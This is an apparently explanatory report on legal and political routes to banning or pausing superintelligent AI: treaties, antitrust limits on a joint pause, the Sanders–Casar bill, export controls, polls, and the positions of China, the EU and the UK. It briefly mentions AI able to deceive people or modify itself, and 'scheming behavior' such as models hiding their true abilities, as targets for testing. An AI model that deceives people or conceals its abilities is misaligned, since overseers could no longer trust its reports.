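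A president can make some agreements alone, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again, so China would have reason to trust such a promise only until the next election. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government can commit to limiting its armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody knows whether a court would count AI as an armament.

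| Route | Votes needed | Could it bind companies? | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | Usually only with a further law | The president withdraws |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A House majority and usually 60 senators | Yes, if Congress adds penalties | The president withdraws, though the penalties stay until Congress repeals them |
| Executive agreement | None | Only through existing powers | The president withdraws |
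| Domestic law | A House majority and usually 60 senators | Yes | Congress repeals it, or the government stops enforcing it |

The president can veto the second and fourth of these, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Since Trump opposes a slowdown, a domestic ban might need 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is more support than a treaty requires. If the ban passed, he would still run the agencies that had to enforce it.

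### Why the companies can't simply agree to stop

American AI companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds, typically including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is a promise by competitors not to develop or sell new products, so it could easily fall into this category.

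A company that pauses on its own is legally safe, because it has not agreed to anything with a rival. The risk grows as companies make firmer promises. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies its rivals, which then stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. This carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but much more if the companies formally agree to do so. Having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

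Antitrust law conflicts with the logic of an assurance game. Companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties before they can trust one another to stop, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a valid defence either. In 1978, an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk from AI. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which the federal government can't stop.

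The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that four subscribers had sued the companies on behalf of everyone who pays for their chatbots. The subscribers argue that the companies made an agreement largely in public on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three endorsed it. They also argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for rules. To win, they will have to show that the companies actually made an agreement, since competitors are free to hold and express the same opinion.

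Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not have to wait for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants strict rules for AI, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Some critics of corporate power agree with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

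Antitrust specialists seem to prefer something milder than an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them, and most opposed a new exemption but many wanted official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could make a limited exchange of safety information much less risky, but it would not stop subscribers from suing, so it is probably too weak to support a full pause.

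The Defense Production Act of 1950 already contains a stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The act might allow an AI pause without a new law, but only if the president supported one.

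Some state politicians have asked the companies to go ahead anyway. On September 3, five legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate together and outsiders would verify. The legislators thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

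The letter gives the companies no legal protection. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly decides to replace competition with regulation and then supervises the result. A company that accepted the legislators' invitation would be doing roughly what the subscribers call illegal. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term, is for Congress to order every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

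### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An outline released three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was stricter because it also covered AI that only matched people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

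The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules.

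People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Their outline also proposed a "corporate death penalty."

Because nobody can easily test for superintelligence, the bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

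Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that this list would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, both of which are banned traits. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, fund or possess such a system, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

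This objection is hard to answer as the bill stands. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a ban on possessing any model that can deceive people could cover most chatbots. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would let companies keep their existing models. Congress could fix the problem by setting a minimum level of each trait at which the ban applies, though it would need tests that reliably measure those traits.

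Other critics object to the aim of the bill. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours technological growth, called a ban "a profound mistake", arguing that better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for a deal with China, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

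The bill has supporters inside the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

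Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. Neither house had passed it by early December, and it will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would address only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. He raised the idea a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. A narrower bill would be easier to explain, but Congress would still have to set a limit on how much AI can help with research.

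In September 2025, the Republican senator Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would look for signs of "scheming behavior", such as the hiding of a model's true abilities, and would have 360 days to send Congress a permanent plan. The bill would create the testers that a conditional treaty needs, but it would not ban superintelligence.

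### What existing powers can do

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take AI models off the market without a new law. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, and the models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October). The government feared that people could get around the safeguards that kept the models from helping with cyberattacks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that the White House had to rely on export controls because the country has no specific AI safety law.

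Export controls can apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as an export. Courts have little power to review the department's decisions. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had comparable abilities, and the company divided access to it into restricted tiers, as Nolan reported. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

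These powers are a poor substitute for a ban, because an American company could probably still train a more dangerous model for its own American staff. The government can also reverse its decision without a vote, as it did after less than three weeks. A Chinese official could have taken the episode as evidence that Washington wanted to keep powerful AI for itself.

Still, it weakens the argument that governments act too slowly to control AI. The government stopped the release of two leading products almost immediately, and the company obeyed. Biden also used existing law to gather information, issuing an order in 2023 under the Defense Production Act that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in 2025. A president who wanted to join a treaty could use such reports to start verification while Congress debated a law.

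### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. An October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, had the heading *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A person can believe that without wanting to ban superintelligence, so polls that offer specific choices are more useful.

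The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing it, either permanently or until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

Gallup asked 3,128 adults a more general question in the spring of 2025. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. By Graham's rough thresholds, 80% support should be almost irresistible. But about eight in ten respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many evidently wanted both safety and an American lead, and they did not have to choose between the two when answering the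 question about rules.

Support seems to hold up when a poll question mentions foreign rivals, though the evidence is limited. In the summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could choose it and still feel they were resisting China.

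In another question from that poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. Neither question was about whether the United States should stop if China carried on. The 1960s polls on nuclear testing suggest that support would fall sharply if China did.

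It is less clear that AI affects how people vote. Very few Americans named AI in 2025 when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. By September 2026, lawmakers faced growing pressure as opinion soured on AI and data centres, according to Garekar. Possible presidential candidates for 2028 hurried to publish plans. Maryland's governor proposed new regulation, and California's governor ordered his officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

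Some of this pressure is about electricity, jobs or the environment. A data centre near someone's home resembles the strontium in children's teeth more than superintelligence does, because its harm is local and visible. Campaigners have tried to connect concerns about data centres with concerns about superintelligence. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. But a politician could satisfy angry neighbours by moving a data centre or lowering their electricity bills, without doing anything about superintelligence.

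The midterm elections in November don't clearly show whether voters want a ban. Candidates were also arguing about prices, immigration and Trump, and no state held a referendum on superintelligence like those on the nuclear freeze in 1982. But the lawmakers who take office in January will have heard more about AI from voters than their predecessors did.

### Campaigners and industry money

The campaign for a ban crosses party lines. In September, Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Republicans such as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute lobby politicians directly, and the Alliance for Secure AI presents a deal with China as a way to end "reckless competition".

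Their opponents have a lot of money. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI rules. It had raised about $125 million by the end of that year. Alex Bores, who signed the letter from the state legislators, was one of its first targets when he ran for Congress. Companies also lobby directly. In 2024, Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI spent $1.8 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

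The side with more money has sometimes lost. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, although much of the industry wanted the provision. But stopping a provision is easier than passing a ban, because supporters of a ban have to win at every stage.

The wider economy may be a bigger obstacle than campaign donations. Axios reported that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth is in shares. A ban that lowered share prices would hurt many people who told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down. The industry is divided, since Altman says OpenAI helped write *Pacing the Frontier* while Nvidia's chief executive dismisses the risks as exaggerated.

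### How China could make a ban law

China could adopt a ban on superintelligence much faster than the United States, where 34 senators can block a treaty. The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, ratifies important treaties and passes most laws, and it does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. The government can also act before a law is ready. In July 2021, it ordered companies that tutored children in core school subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of a very large industry within months.

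China's AI rules mostly concern products. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules and, if their services could influence public opinion, submit to a security assessment. Those rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they would not stop a secret training run. China has discussed a general AI law for years but has preferred narrower measures. In November 2026, its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could support a treaty, but they would not necessarily forbid companies to build powerful AI.

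Chinese people are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In China, Ipsos reached mainly urban, educated people with internet access, and respondents may hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. Even so, there is little sign of public pressure for a ban there.

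The Party's control lets China adopt a ban easily, but it also makes the ban hard to trust. If the American government secretly exempted one company, a competitor could sue and journalists could report the exemption. In China, the same leaders who ordered a ban could make an exception for the army, and no independent court or newspaper would be likely to reveal it. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to want inspections even if China passed a ban.

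### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has a law that could help enforce a ban. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The Sanders–Casar pause would begin at the same threshold. The developer has to assess that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a dangerous model off the European market.

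The EU's AI Act does not limit training, and it exempts military AI. For a ban to become law, the Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, would have to approve it. Companies build few frontier models in Europe, so the ban would matter more for restricting access to a market that American companies want.

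The British government can ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects, and a majority in the House of Commons is normally enough to pass a law. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, then repeatedly put them off. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the Commons and the Lords had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could directly affect a leading laboratory, though Google could move much of the work abroad.

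### Should one country ban it first?

Some supporters of a ban want the United States to pass its own law without waiting for China. A law that cost American companies billions would be far more convincing than a speech. China could also check compliance fairly easily, since thousands of employees would know about a violation and many would be free to talk. And the law would remove one of Beijing's main reasons for doubt, that an American president may sign a treaty Congress then refuses to carry out.

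Opponents expect China to take the lead instead. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. Congress could easily need longer than that to create and staff a new department. Two precedents give some support to the opponents' view: the Soviet Union did not follow Nixon in giving up biological weapons, and the United States did not join Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests.

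The two-country example suggests both sides could be right, depending on what China wants. If China were sure the United States had stopped, its best choice would be to stop too at C = 100, but to build at C = 50. An American law would therefore end the race if C = 100, but China would win it if C = 50.

Congress would have to decide without knowing whether China would follow a US ban. Suppose that C = 100 for the United States and that China is certain to keep building if the United States does. Continuing to build is then worth −12 to the United States. If it bans superintelligence unilaterally, it gets 0 if China follows and −19 if China does not, so the ban is worthwhile only if the chance that China follows is above 7 in 19, or about 37%. After Trump's remarks about winning and the new chip controls in November, few members of Congress are likely to think the chance is that high.

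The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence would do little to reduce the United States' lead, since no company has built one yet, but its pause at 10²⁵ operations would affect the lead immediately, because companies could no longer train the large models that keep them ahead. Congress could pass the ban without the pause, but that would give China less evidence of restraint and do less to stop American companies from getting close to superintelligence.

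Congress has also passed a ban that depended on what other countries did. A 1992 law prohibited American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the prohibition, but the United States still did not resume testing. An AI law could instead take effect only once China adopted matching limits and both countries could check them. The United States would then not have to stop alone, and China would know that Congress had already agreed. The weak point would be the decision that China has met the conditions. If that decision were left to the president, one who wanted to win the race could keep the ban from taking effect by never making it.
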